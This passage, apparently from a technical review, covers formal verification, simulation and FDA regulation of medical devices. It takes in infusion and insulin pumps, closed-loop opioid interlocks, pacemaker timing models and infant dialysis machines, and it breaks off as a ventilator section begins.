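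The property proved in that example differs from the FDA requirement. The FDA requires the volume settings to *cover* the range from a minimum to a maximum, so the user must be able to reach the values in between. The proof shows that the volume never leaves the range, which would also be true of an interface stuck at zero. The researchers warn that a match between the rules and the interface can be formally valid and still have the wrong meaning, for example if "displayed value" is matched to a variable that the pump never displays.

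The choice of requirements also limits the result. The researchers found that almost half of the 97 requirements relate to the interface, but the FDA derived them from controller hazards. None requires the pump to block an invalid key sequence such as 9.9.1, or to show 0.9 instead of .9, although a nurse can misread .9 as 9. The interface could therefore pass all five checks without either protection. In *A Hazard Analysis Method for Systematic Identification of Safety Requirements*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues later proposed a way to find interface requirements, because formal checks depend on a comprehensive list.

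### The T34 syringe driver

Programmers can also write the requirements into the code itself. In SPARK Ada, each part of a program can have a contract like those in the Minnesota model. The assumption is called a precondition and the guarantee a postcondition. The tool GNATprove then tries to prove that the code meets its contracts. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, a Swansea University master's dissertation, applied this method to a prototype of the T34, a portable syringe pump for palliative care. The pump's software identifies the syringe and spreads its contents over 24 hours without the nurse entering a dose, so 22 mL runs at about 0.92 mL an hour.

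One study inferred the pump's behaviour from training documents, drew it as a state machine, and checked it by hand against the safety requirements. These include a maximum rate of 5 mL an hour, an alert when an infusion has stopped for more than five minutes, and an alert when someone holds a key down for three minutes.

GNATprove's "Silver" level means that the code has no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for the computer to store. "Gold" means that it also meets its contracts. The prototype's three main parts, which handle syringes, the display and control, reached Silver. Reaching Silver does not show that the alerts sound when they should, or that each message fits on the pump's small screen.

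The function that calculates the flow rate has a precondition that the volume is above zero and a postcondition that the rate is above zero and at most 5 mL an hour. The published log lists proofs that the arithmetic is safe but has no entry for the postcondition. The precondition alone does not guarantee the postcondition, because a volume of 240 mL would give a rate of 10 mL an hour. Another part of the program would have to rule out such a volume.

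The proofs do not cover the library that draws the screen and buttons, because it was outside SPARK. The author also assumed that keys never stick, although one of the requirements covers a key that stays down. The author found the clearest interface problem in the dissertation by reading the screen, not by using the prover. When a syringe is in place, the T34 shows "Check Syringe" above "Loaded Correctly". A nurse could take the first line as an instruction and reinsert a syringe that the pump has already accepted.

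### Proof and usability testing

In a usability test, nurses or patients carry out realistic tasks on a device while observers record their mistakes. A proof covers every key sequence in the model, but a usability test can easily miss a defect that depends on particular numbers. Suppose one entry in 1,000 falls in the range where the keypad pump loses the decimal point. If 20 nurses each make 30 entries, the chance that none of the 600 triggers the fault is 0.999^600, or about 55%.

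A proof about the display, however, does not show whether people look at it. The keypad pump displays 1001 after the user types 100.1, so a nurse who reads the screen before pressing "start" will catch the error. Finding out how often nurses do this requires observing them. Under the rule for the decimal key, any error message counts as a safe outcome, but a nurse who sees "HIGH" after typing 200.1 may not understand what is wrong. Only tests with users can show whether the message makes sense to them. Tests with patients also matter, because many now operate their own pumps without a nurse's training.

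The methods can also support each other. Masci and colleagues used their PVS models to produce realistic pictures of pumps with working buttons, so that clinicians and usability specialists could try the key sequences that the analysis had found. Usability specialists often join a project late, and such a prototype lets them start earlier.

Observation is also needed to set some of the numbers in a proof. The design of the pump that stored 10 after a one-second pause was based on an assumption about how quickly people type. Engineers could rewrite the software and prove that it never ends an entry until the user has paused for at least five seconds. But they would have to watch nurses at work to know whether five seconds is long enough for a nurse who has turned to answer a patient.

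## Pumps that measure the patient and adjust the dose

A conventional pump delivers the dose that a nurse or patient has set. A closed-loop system uses a sensor, a control algorithm and a pump to measure the patient and adjust the dose itself, so engineers have to prove things about the patient as well as the pump. They can use a formal model of the pump alone to prove that two boluses never start less than six minutes apart, but proving that the patient's blood oxygen never falls to a dangerous level also requires a model of how the body handles the drug.

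### A model of drug concentration

The simplest patient model treats the body as one well-mixed compartment of volume V. The pump adds drug at a constant rate R, and the body removes it in proportion to the amount present, at a rate k per hour (first-order elimination). The concentration C changes according to

dC/dt = R/V − k × C

and, if the patient starts with no drug in the body,

C(t) = R/(k × V) × (1 − e^(−kt))

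For an invented drug with R = 2 mg an hour, V = 20 litres and k = 0.2 per hour, the concentration rises towards 2/(0.2 × 20) = 0.5 mg per litre and reaches half that level in about 3.5 hours.

Nobody knows the exact k of a new patient. Suppose that studies of similar patients put it between 0.1 and 0.3, and that the drug becomes dangerous above 0.8 mg per litre:

| Elimination rate k (per hour) | Final concentration (mg per litre) | Reaches 0.8 mg per litre |
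|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | Never |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | After 16 hours |

A patient who eliminates the drug more slowly retains more of what has already been infused, so the patient with the lowest k always has the highest concentration. The curve for k = 0.1 is therefore an upper bound for everyone in the range, even if a patient's k drifts within the range during treatment. To keep every patient below 0.8, an engineer needs to check only that curve, which limits R to 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 mg an hour.

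At that rate, a patient with k = 0.3 settles at 0.27 mg per litre, a third of the limit, and may still be in pain. This is why a pump might measure each patient instead of giving everyone the dose that is safe for the patient who clears the drug most slowly. But once the dose depends on the measurements, that patient may receive the least drug, and checking one extreme value of k no longer covers the others.

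### Stopping an opioid pump in time

A PCA pump's dose limits do not protect a patient if a nurse enters them wrongly, someone loads the wrong drug concentration, or a relative presses the button. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, working with Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital, designed a safety interlock that responds to the patient's condition, whatever caused the overdose. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, measures heart rate and blood oxygen saturation. A supervisor program reads the measurements over a network and stops the pump if they suggest that breathing is failing.

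*Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, by Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, divides the patient's possible states into safe, alarming and critical regions. The supervisor stops the pump when the patient enters the alarming region, and the patient must never reach the critical one. The pump must stop within t_crit, the shortest time a patient can take to cross the alarming region.

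Mangharam and Pappas (2012), in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, add up the longest delay at each step:

| Step | Longest delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter produces a reading | 1.0 |
| Network carries the messages | 0.5 |
| Supervisor decides | 0.2 |
| Pump processes the command | 0.1 |
| Pump comes to a stop | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.8 |

To find t_crit, they describe the falling oxygen saturation as a curve that drops quickly at first and then levels off at a value S_min. If α is the speed of the fall, H1 is the saturation at which the alarming region begins and H2 is the saturation at which the critical region begins, then

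t_crit = (1/α) × ln((H1 − S_min)/(H2 − S_min))

The slides label H1 as heart rate and H2 as oxygen saturation, but the formula follows from the curve only if H1 and H2 are levels of the same measurement.

With invented values of 93% for H1, 88% for H2 and 70% for S_min, a patient with α = 0.5 per minute takes 29 seconds to cross the alarming region. At α = 2 per minute the crossing takes 7.4 seconds, which is still longer than the 3.8-second delay. At α = 4 per minute it takes 3.7 seconds, so the pump stops too late.

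The study combined two kinds of model. A Simulink model with three compartments, representing drug in the blood and tissues, reproduced the continuous changes in the patient and supplied the timing. The team then put that timing into a simpler UPPAAL model of the pump, oximeter, network, supervisor and patient. UPPAAL can handle delays but not the equations for drug concentration, so dividing the work this way made the proof possible. Pajic and colleagues report three properties checked in UPPAAL:

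- The patient never enters the critical region.
- If the patient enters the alarming region, the pump eventually stops.
- If oxygen saturation falls below a further threshold, it eventually rises again.

The stopping property has no deadline, so the patient's protection comes from the critical-region property, which depends on t_crit being correct.

According to Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, the study represented the patient's parameters as ranges and used the minimum t_crit, the time to reach the critical region, over all combinations. This is the right choice because a proof for the fastest-deteriorating patient covers the others. In their slides, Mangharam and Pappas instead mention an upper bound on t_crit for uncertain parameters, which would be unsafe because some patients would reach the critical region sooner. They also suggest simulation for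 more complex cases, but the simulated patients may not include the one who deteriorates fastest.

The patient model could also hide an overdose because the study assumed a linear relationship between drug concentration and vital signs. In the one-compartment model, the concentration starts to fall as soon as the pump stops, so the modeled patient begins to recover at once. But morphine can take many minutes to reach its peak effect, so a real patient's breathing may continue to worsen after the motor has stopped. Proving that the pump stops in time does not rule this out. Lee and colleagues add that oxygen saturation can fall too late to prevent harm, and that a capnometer, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide, detects the problem much sooner but is more expensive and invasive. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (2020) models an interlock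 that receives both measurements, as part of a method for checking message timing.

The study did not determine where the alarming region should begin. If the region is too small, the pump stops too late, and if it is too large, false alarms interrupt pain relief.

### When a stop command does not arrive

A pump that waits for a stop command keeps infusing if the network loses that command. *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* (2010) showed that a simple controller from the literature did not guarantee safety under certain failures, and described a more complex one that did.

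Mangharam and Pappas propose replacing "start" and "stop" commands with permission to run for a limited time. The supervisor keeps renewing the permission while the patient is safe. If the renewal messages stop arriving, the permission expires and the infusion stops.

The permission has to be short enough for the fastest-deteriorating patient. In the worst case, the supervisor grants it based on a reading taken just before the patient enters the alarming region, and the network then fails. The pump can keep running for the 3.8 seconds of delay plus the full length of the permission. If t_crit is 7.4 seconds, the permission can last at most about 3.5 seconds. The supervisor must renew it before it expires, and even a brief network failure will stop the infusion.

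*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a related design in which the supervisor sends each device a list of commands for the coming rounds. A device that misses an update works through its list and then switches to a fail-safe mode. The design tolerates short interruptions, but only if the supervisor can predict several rounds ahead which commands will be safe. The original version also assumes that the supervisor is always correct, so it does not protect against one that sends the wrong list.

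### Why insulin is harder

An opioid pump can safely stop for a while, but Lee and colleagues point out that an insulin pump has no such safe state, since too little insulin is also harmful. Sensor error also matters more. A glucose sensor can be wrong by up to 15%, so when it reads 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the patient's true level can be just under 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar.

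If the controller of the Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin system made by Insulet, receives no glucose data for 20 minutes, the pump delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics. The patient then gets roughly the treatment a conventional pump would provide. However, insulin that the controller gave earlier may still be lowering blood sugar. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the total amount delivered, including drug to which the body has not yet responded.

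### The Virginia/Padova simulator

Testing a new insulin controller on people is risky, and animals respond to insulin differently than people do. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a computer simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, who produce little or no insulin. In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of certain control strategies.

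The simulator has equations for the stomach and gut, glucose in the body, and insulin, and it also models errors in the glucose sensor and the pump. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes the simulator's 300 virtual people: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers generated them by drawing the equations' parameters at random from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes.

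The virtual people differ greatly in how much insulin they need. Among the adults, one unit covers between 4.6 and 21.1 grams of carbohydrate, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the Padova researchers. For a 60-gram meal, one adult would need about 13 units and another about 3, so a controller that gave everyone the average dose would endanger some of them.

According to the review *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator runs 24 hours of closed-loop control in under two seconds, so simulating one day for all 300 people takes about ten minutes. The review warns that a controller that performs well in simulation may not perform well in patients. But simulation can show that a controller is unstable or handles extreme situations badly, so developers can reject it before a clinical trial.

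Successive versions have corrected some of the gaps:

| Version | Main additions | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Meals and insulin in 300 virtual people | Underestimated low blood sugar |
| 2013 | Stronger insulin action at low glucose; the hormone glucagon, which raises blood sugar | The same response at any time of day |
| 2017 | Daily changes in insulin sensitivity, the early-morning rise in blood sugar, several types of insulin, a new sensor error model | No physical activity |

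The gap in the 2008 version was dangerous because it could make a controller that gave too much insulin look safer than it was. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues submitted a corrected version to the FDA in 2013 and described it in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014). *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in both early versions a meal had the same effect at breakfast as at dinner. Neither version could therefore show whether a controller gave enough insulin for the early-morning rise in glucose. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) say in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* that the 2017 changes extended the simulator's valid range to whole days.

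Exercise can make the body much more sensitive to insulin, but the simulator does not model exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. The Omnipod 5 has an activity setting that reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL, and a simulator without exercise cannot show whether that reduction is large enough. In 2019, Resalat and colleagues at Oregon Health and Science University published an alternative that includes exercise, *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. They built its virtual population from data on 20 patients, which is a small group for estimating how widely people vary.

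### Testing insulin controllers in simulation

Mangharam and Pappas report that their group programmed five insulin guidelines from a hospital's intensive care unit as controllers and tested them on the 30 virtual people in a smaller version of the simulator. Some virtual people had low blood sugar or large swings in glucose. The guidelines were fixed tables that did not account for differences in insulin sensitivity, so a rate that suited one patient was too high for another.

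The simulator represents people with type 1 diabetes, whereas intensive care patients have many different conditions. The test shows that the tables can fail, but not how often they would fail in that unit. Software can also apply a table differently from the nurses it was written for. In an example from the FDA, staff in a study changed the infusion rate once an hour. If software applies the same rules more often, the manufacturer should consider how that affects safety.

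A simulation covers only the patients and meals that someone chose to run. Mangharam and Pappas describe a way to extend each run to a range of cases. Suppose a virtual person's glucose never falls below 82 mg/dL and the limit is 70, which leaves a margin of 12. If a separate calculation shows that everyone with a similar insulin sensitivity stays within 10 mg/dL of that curve, none of them can fall below 70. Engineers repeat this for other sensitivities until the runs cover the full range. If the calculation allows a difference of 15, which exceeds the margin, they have to divide the range more finely.

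The group had applied the method to linear systems, including an electrical transmission line with about 80 variables, and to a simple nonlinear system. They only proposed it for insulin, with separate checks for insulin-resistant, average and insulin-sensitive people. The detailed insulin model is nonlinear, with about 20 variables and 30 parameters, so bounding the difference between two people is much harder.

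Formal methods are easier to apply to the controller alone. *A Model-Based Approach to Support Validation of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* expresses three safety requirements as properties and checks a model of insulin pump software against them with Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial analysis tool. The researchers had simulated the whole system in another program that did not support formal verification, so they first had to rebuild the model in Simulink. The result applies to the rebuilt version, as with the hand translation of the FDA's PCA model into UPPAAL.

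### Monitors that override unsafe commands

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each command before the pump carries it out. This approach requires proof that the monitor detects dangerous commands and replaces them with safe ones, but not that the controller is always right.

*Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control* (2010) demonstrates a "command shaper" on a syringe pump that delivers a pain reliever. Each bolus can last at most 30 seconds, boluses must be at least 10 seconds apart, and the pump can give at most three in any three minutes. The researchers tested whether the command shaper enforced these limits by sending it requests too close together. They assumed that the basal rate alone never causes an overdose. The dose limit in Kansas State University's PCA specification failed because it left out basal flow, so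 this assumption would need to be checked separately for each patient.

Fixed limits suit insulin less well because a dose that is dangerous in one situation is necessary in another. Two units may be right when a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL and rising, but could cause severe low blood sugar when it is 90 mg/dL and falling, especially if earlier insulin is still active. A monitor for insulin therefore has to check the patient's state as well as the dose.

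*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) develops monitors of this kind. The main test used OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, with models of ten real adults. A second test used a different controller with 30 virtual people from the 2013 Virginia/Padova simulator. Ten adults are too few to represent everyone who might use such a system, and the main test included no children.

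A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller is exposed to the same measurement errors. If the glucose sensor reads 180 when the true value is 90, both programs can accept a dose that is too large. Protection against that error requires an independent measurement or a limit that does not depend on the reading. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) argues that most earlier safety evaluations either relied on risky clinical tests or could not assess how well a pump withstands adverse events. Simulating faults avoids the clinical risk, and developers of newer controllers still depend on simulation. For example, a neural-network controller with a safety limiter was tried on 20 virtual patients.

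### Why believe a simulation?

The FDA accepted the Virginia/Padova simulator for one purpose. Its guidance on simulations in general, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms and builds on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022) counted nine steps in the draft framework.

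The manufacturer first states the context of use, meaning the question the simulation will help answer and how the simulation will be used to answer it. The amount of evidence required depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that screens controllers before a supervised clinical trial needs less evidence than one that replaces the trial. This helps explain why the Virginia/Padova simulator was useful in 2008 despite its gaps, since trials in people still followed.

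Verifying the model means checking whether the computer solves the equations correctly. In the one-compartment example with k = 0.2, the exact concentration after five hours is 0.316 mg per litre. A simple program that updates the concentration in one-hour steps gives 0.336, about 6% too high. Six-minute steps reduce the error to 0.6%.

Validation means checking whether the equations describe real patients. Researchers compare the model's predictions with measurements they did not use to build it. If they chose k to fit ten patients' blood samples, a good fit to those samples is weak evidence that the model works for others, so they need samples from other patients. They also have to vary the uncertain parameters. Changing k from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the final concentration in the example, so a single prediction based on k = 0.2 would be misleading.

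The validation data must also match the context of use. Data from single meals provide little evidence about overnight control, and the FDA asks manufacturers to justify using animal data to predict human responses. It also expects the model used to test a controller to be generally different from the one used to design it, and often more detailed. If engineers design an opioid controller with the one-compartment model and test it on the same model, the tests will never include a patient whose breathing worsens after the pump stops.

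### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is non-binding and covers automated insulin delivery, anaesthesia, ventilation and blood pressure control. It recommends that manufacturers work out how patients differ and how one patient changes over time, for example because of illness or another drug. They should then test the device under the worst conditions they can reasonably foresee, including sensor noise, lost signals and a pump that delivers the wrong amount.

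The agency distinguishes two forms of simulated testing. In entirely virtual testing, software represents the patient and every part of the device, so engineers can run many cases quickly. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the real device to a simulated patient. This can reveal problems that a virtual test would miss, such as the delays that Kim measured on the Baxter pump. The test equipment adds its own delays, so manufacturers have to measure those too.

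Automation can also hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding and a controller keeps the blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug, the blood pressure alarm never sounds. The guidance therefore recommends displaying how much drug the device is delivering, with an alarm if necessary, and testing whether users trust the automation too much. According to *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of devices that control blood pressure this way, all current systems still need human supervision.

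Mangharam and Pappas asked who the manufacturer of a networked PCA system is, and the same question arises for any system assembled from several companies' products. For insulin, the FDA classifies the parts separately. T1D Exchange, a US diabetes organisation, explains that a controller can connect to an integrated glucose monitor and to a pump designed to accept commands from other devices. In December 2019 the FDA created a category for the software that links the monitor and pump, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. The category is Class II, the middle level of risk, with special controls that apply to every product in it. The controller must communicate securely and reliably, so that the pump receives, carries out and confirms each dose command.

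According to MobiHealthNews, the FDA acknowledged at that first authorisation that risks remained, listing wrong or delayed doses, lost communication between devices, and attacks on cybersecurity weaknesses. Later controllers can use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares a product with one already on sale. The Innolitics summary for a later version of Tandem's Control-IQ controller describes a comparison with the earlier version, compliance with the special controls, and a clinical study intended mainly to show that the new version was not appreciably worse. The route remains in regular use. The FDA cleared a new submission for the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025, and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic software that responds to predicted low glucose.

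A clinical study tests the whole system on real people, and so includes exercise, missed meals and sensor faults, which the simulators represent imperfectly or not at all. But it can easily miss rare events. If none of 300 participants has a severe episode of low blood sugar, the true rate over the same period could still be about 1%, or 1,000 in every 100,000 users.

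## The same methods on pacemakers, dialysis machines and ventilators

A pacemaker, like an automated insulin pump, measures the patient and decides what to deliver. It is easier to model than the pump because it delivers short electrical pulses and its safety depends mostly on timing. Dialysis machines and ventilators move blood or air, follow long sequences of steps and need staff to set them up. Researchers have applied the methods used on infusion pumps to all three devices, but their access to real products has varied widely.

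### The pacemaker challenge

*End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) notes that most pacemakers are proprietary and that only the manufacturer knows the details. In 2007 the manufacturer Boston Scientific released the specification of a previous-generation pacemaker as a shared problem for researchers, and the Software Quality Research Laboratory (SQRL) at McMaster University ran the challenge. According to SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, entrants could submit anything from formal requirements to complete software for a specified processor. The organisers also planned a simulated licensing process to explore what evidence a regulator might want. In *The Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems*, Wassyng later judged that the challenge had suffered from a lack of focus but had been unexpectedly successful in teaching.

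In a healthy heart, an electrical signal makes the two upper chambers (atria) contract. After a short delay that lets the two lower chambers (ventricles) fill, it makes them contract too. If the signal is too slow or fails to get through, a pacemaker can replace it. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle, and each wire can detect a natural beat or trigger a beat with an electrical pulse. The pacemaker sends a pulse only if no natural beat arrives before a deadline.

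Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, described this behaviour with five timed automata, one for each timer:

| Timer | Value (ms) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | 1,000 | Longest time between two ventricular beats |
| Atrioventricular interval | 150 | Longest wait for a ventricular beat after an atrial beat |
| Upper rate interval | 400 | Shortest time from a ventricular beat to a paced one |
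| Ventricular refractory period | 150 | Disregard ventricular signals just after a ventricular beat |
| Atrial refractory period | 100 | Do not respond to atrial signals just after a ventricular beat |

If the heart produces no beats of its own, the pacemaker triggers the atria 850 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat and the ventricles 150 milliseconds later, which gives 60 beats a minute. If the atria beat naturally 700 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, the pacemaker triggers the ventricles 150 milliseconds later unless they beat first, so it follows the patient's own rhythm. When the atria beat very fast, the upper rate interval stops the pacemaker from triggering the ventricles more than 150 times a minute.

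### Two ways to drive a heart too fast

The researchers first paired the pacemaker with a very simple heart model, in which each chamber can beat at any moment. They used the UPPAAL model checker to prove that consecutive ventricular beats are never more than 1,000 milliseconds apart and that the pacemaker never triggers the ventricles less than 400 milliseconds after their last beat. Because the heart model allows every possible sequence of beats, the proof covers any patient, but only for the timer values in the table.

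A pacemaker would satisfy both rules even if it kept a resting patient's heart at 150 beats a minute all day. Pacemaker-mediated tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that the device itself causes. Manufacturers already knew of two forms and had added corrections, so Jiang and colleagues restricted the model heart until each form appeared, then checked whether the correction removed it.

In the first form, the atria beat abnormally fast. The natural connection between the chambers blocks most of these beats, so the ventricles keep a reasonable rate, but the pacemaker acts as a second connection and passes many of them on. Boston Scientific's correction keeps a count that goes up for each interval between atrial beats shorter than 350 milliseconds and down for each longer one. If the count reaches eight and is still positive eight ventricular beats later, the pacemaker stops following the atria.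 It starts following them again when the count returns to zero.

UPPAAL found two faults in the model of this correction. One broke the lower rate rule, which had held before the researchers added the correction. If the last ventricular beat was at time 0 and an atrial beat at 990 milliseconds makes the pacemaker start following the atria again, the pacemaker waits 150 milliseconds from the atrial beat and triggers the ventricles at 1,140 milliseconds instead of 1,000. This fault is small because the delay is never more than 150 milliseconds.

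The other fault can disable the correction. For the first 50 milliseconds after each ventricular beat, the pacemaker ignores atrial signals. Suppose the atria beat every 200 milliseconds and the pacemaker triggers the ventricles every 400. If every second atrial beat falls in the ignored period, the pacemaker measures atrial intervals of 400 milliseconds. It treats these as slow, so the count never rises and the pacemaker keeps driving the ventricles at 150 beats a minute. The researchers built their model from published descriptions, so a commercial pacemaker may have a safeguard that the model lacks.

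The second form is a loop. A ventricular beat sometimes travels backwards to the atria, where the pacemaker detects it as a new atrial beat and triggers the ventricles, and that beat also travels backwards. Each response follows the specification. A test that plays a fixed recording into the pacemaker cannot reveal the loop, because the recording does not react to the pacemaker's pulses. The simple heart model could not produce the loop either, because its chambers beat independently and the researchers had limited them to healthy rates. They had to add a connection between the chambers before UPPAAL could find the loop.

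Boston Scientific's correction checks for 16 consecutive intervals that differ from the first by no more than 32 milliseconds. It then stops responding to atrial signals once, for 500 milliseconds, which breaks the loop. UPPAAL cannot store an earlier clock reading for comparison, so the researchers modelled a simpler version that compares each interval with the range built into the heart model and acts after eight intervals. They proved that this version ends the loop and satisfies both rate rules. The proof does not cover the manufacturer's algorithm, which has to work when the patient's range is not known in advance.

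### Choosing a heart model

The two cases require different heart models. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues built a series of models, from a detailed network of heart tissue to the simple heart that can beat at any time. They proved that each simpler model allows every behavior of the more detailed one, so a rule that holds for the simplest model holds for the others.

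A counterexample does not carry over in the same way, because the simple heart model may produce a sequence of beats that no real heart could, or one that fits several conditions, only some of them dangerous. When either happens, the researchers repeat the check with a more detailed heart model. They choose the models and judge the counterexamples by hand. This study also checked the safety rules for all combinations of pacemaker settings, which removes the main limitation of the first proof.

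*Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) compares heart models from several groups and gives the same warning that engineers must confirm any problem they find with an abstract model against a more concrete one. The credibility of even the most detailed model depends on how well it resembles a real patient, as it does for simulated people with diabetes.

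### From the pacemaker model to a circuit board

In *Safety-Critical Medical Device Development Using the UPP2SF Model*, Pajic, Jiang and colleagues (2014) generated running code from the basic pacemaker model. Their program, UPP2SF, translates a UPPAAL model into Stateflow, from which a commercial tool generates C. They proved that, for a large class of models, the translated version behaves only in ways the UPPAAL model allows. An earlier Stateflow model that the group had designed by hand violated several of the pacemaker's requirements, partly because some pulses came one clock tick late.

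UPP2SF also removes the simulated heart automatically once an engineer lists the parts that belong to the pacemaker. Kim and colleagues had to do the equivalent step by hand for the PCA pump and considered it the most error-prone part of the work.

The team ran the code on a small processor board and used a signal generator in place of a heart. The board failed seven of the 13 timing requirements when the times had to be exact. The program reads its inputs once every millisecond, so it can detect a heartbeat up to a millisecond late. Processing takes another 0.23 milliseconds, for a total delay of up to 1.23 milliseconds. Boston Scientific's specification allows an error of 4 milliseconds either way, and the board met all 13 requirements within that tolerance. Requirements proved for the model could therefore also hold on the hardware, because the manufacturer had stated how much error was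 acceptable. On Kim's Baxter pump, delays of several hundred milliseconds broke the bolus requirement.

### A dialysis machine built up by refinement

A haemodialysis machine does the work of failed kidneys. It pumps blood out of the body and past a membrane, where waste passes into a fluid on the other side, and then returns the blood. Mashkoor proposed a haemodialysis machine as the shared case study for ABZ 2016, a conference on formal methods, and also modelled one in *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2016). The model was built in Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a very simple model and add one requirement at a time. Each addition is called a refinement, and theorem provers check that it preserves what the earlier model guaranteed.

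Mashkoor's first model contains one rule, that the software must stop the pump and raise an alarm if blood stops flowing in the tubing. The first refinement adds a second rule, requiring the same response if the volume of blood filling the circuit exceeds 400 mL. The engineer then has to prove that no event can break either rule. For example, the proof fails if an event can add 10 mL to a volume of 395 mL and leave the pump running. The engineer has to change the event so that it checks the new volume and stops the pump if necessary.

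Mashkoor's published model covers the parts of the dialysis machine that connect the patient, monitor blood flow and control the temperature of the dialysis fluid. Event-B has no built-in notion of time, so the model represents it with whole numbers. Mashkoor recommends animating the model so that clinicians can watch it respond to events and notice incorrect requirements.

A machine that never starts its pump satisfies every rule about stopping. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) addresses this weakness with a stricter form of refinement, in which a detailed model must not refuse actions that the simpler model guarantees or get stuck in an endless series of internal steps. The researchers applied the check to a dialysis model by Hoang and colleagues and to a model of a railway junction, and found and fixed a bug in the process. They had to restrict the dialysis model to a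 finite number of states, so their result does not cover the whole model.

### A dialysis machine for babies

The Newcastle Infant Dialysis and Ultrafiltration System (NIDUS) is a dialysis machine for babies who weigh less than 8 kg. Conventional circuits hold 50 to 70 mL of blood, but a very small baby may have less than 100 mL in total. NIDUS moves the blood with syringes and holds about 10 mL. Harrison, Freitas and colleagues joined the project when the machine was nearly complete. They analysed its controller with the developers, who had no experience of formal methods, and reported the work in *Formal Techniques in the Safety Analysis of Software Components* (2019).

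The controller's behaviour came from a spreadsheet that lists 93 states and 30 events and gives the next state for each combination. The developers had used this table to create the software's data, so a model generated from it matched the program's logic closely. The analyst wrote the first version of the model by hand in about seven hours. The safety requirements came from the project's risk log, which contained 252 of them. The model checker tested 23 properties in 1.7 seconds, and these provided evidence for 47 of the measures in the log.

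Several properties failed at first. One required one syringe to draw back whenever the other pushed forward. The counterexamples all occurred outside dialysis, and the property held once the team limited it to dialysis. Another required every error event to lead to an error state. It failed when the alarm was inhibited, during the reset stage, and in a restart state, and the team had also put a wrong state on its list of error states. The team judged each of these cases acceptable and excluded it.

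Weakening a property until it passes can hide a fault, because the final version leaves out the cases in which the machine violates the original property. The project reduced this danger by discussing each exclusion with the developers and recording the reason in the safety documents, where a reviewer could challenge it. The machine also has separate hardware protection against bubbles and clots.

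The researchers then examined the controller's 4,500 lines of C and C++ with a tool that proves properties of code. It generated 782 statements to prove and proved 721 of them automatically. They found 50 coding issues, including eight potential bugs, two of which could have serious effects if someone later compiled the program for a different processor. They found no major flaw and judged the current machine safe, with support from tests and simulation. The main benefits were therefore warnings for future versions and clearer evidence that the existing one is safe.

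The analysis was part of the documents for a regulatory submission. Lambert, Sharma and Matthews (2021), in *I-KID study protocol*, report that delays in obtaining a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU, led the team to run its trial as a clinical investigation of an unapproved device. The trial covered 97 babies in six UK hospitals. Lambert, Hiu and colleagues (2023), in *The Infant KIdney Dialysis and Utrafiltration (I-KID) Study*, report that NIDUS removed fluid much more precisely than the usual treatments, with a standard deviation of the error of about 3 mL an hour, against 19. The machine still had no CE mark at that point.

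The trial also ran into problems that a model of the controller would not cover. *Evaluation of efficacy, outcomes and safety of infant haemodialysis and ultrafiltration* (Lambert, Hiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers obtained the main measurement from only 21 of the 35 babies in the NIDUS group, largely because of technical difficulties with the machine. Problems manufacturing its disposable parts paused recruitment four times. More babies died in the NIDUS group (34%) than in the comparison group (16%), but differences in how ill the babies were make the figures hard to interpret. The trial recorded one serious adverse event attributed to the device, and the final report calls for changes to make the machine easier to use.

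### A ventilator certified without formal methods

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In some modes it sets the rhythm itself, and in others the patient triggers each breath. Modes that rely on the patient need a time limit after which the ventilator delivers a breath itself, much like the pacemaker's lower rate interval.

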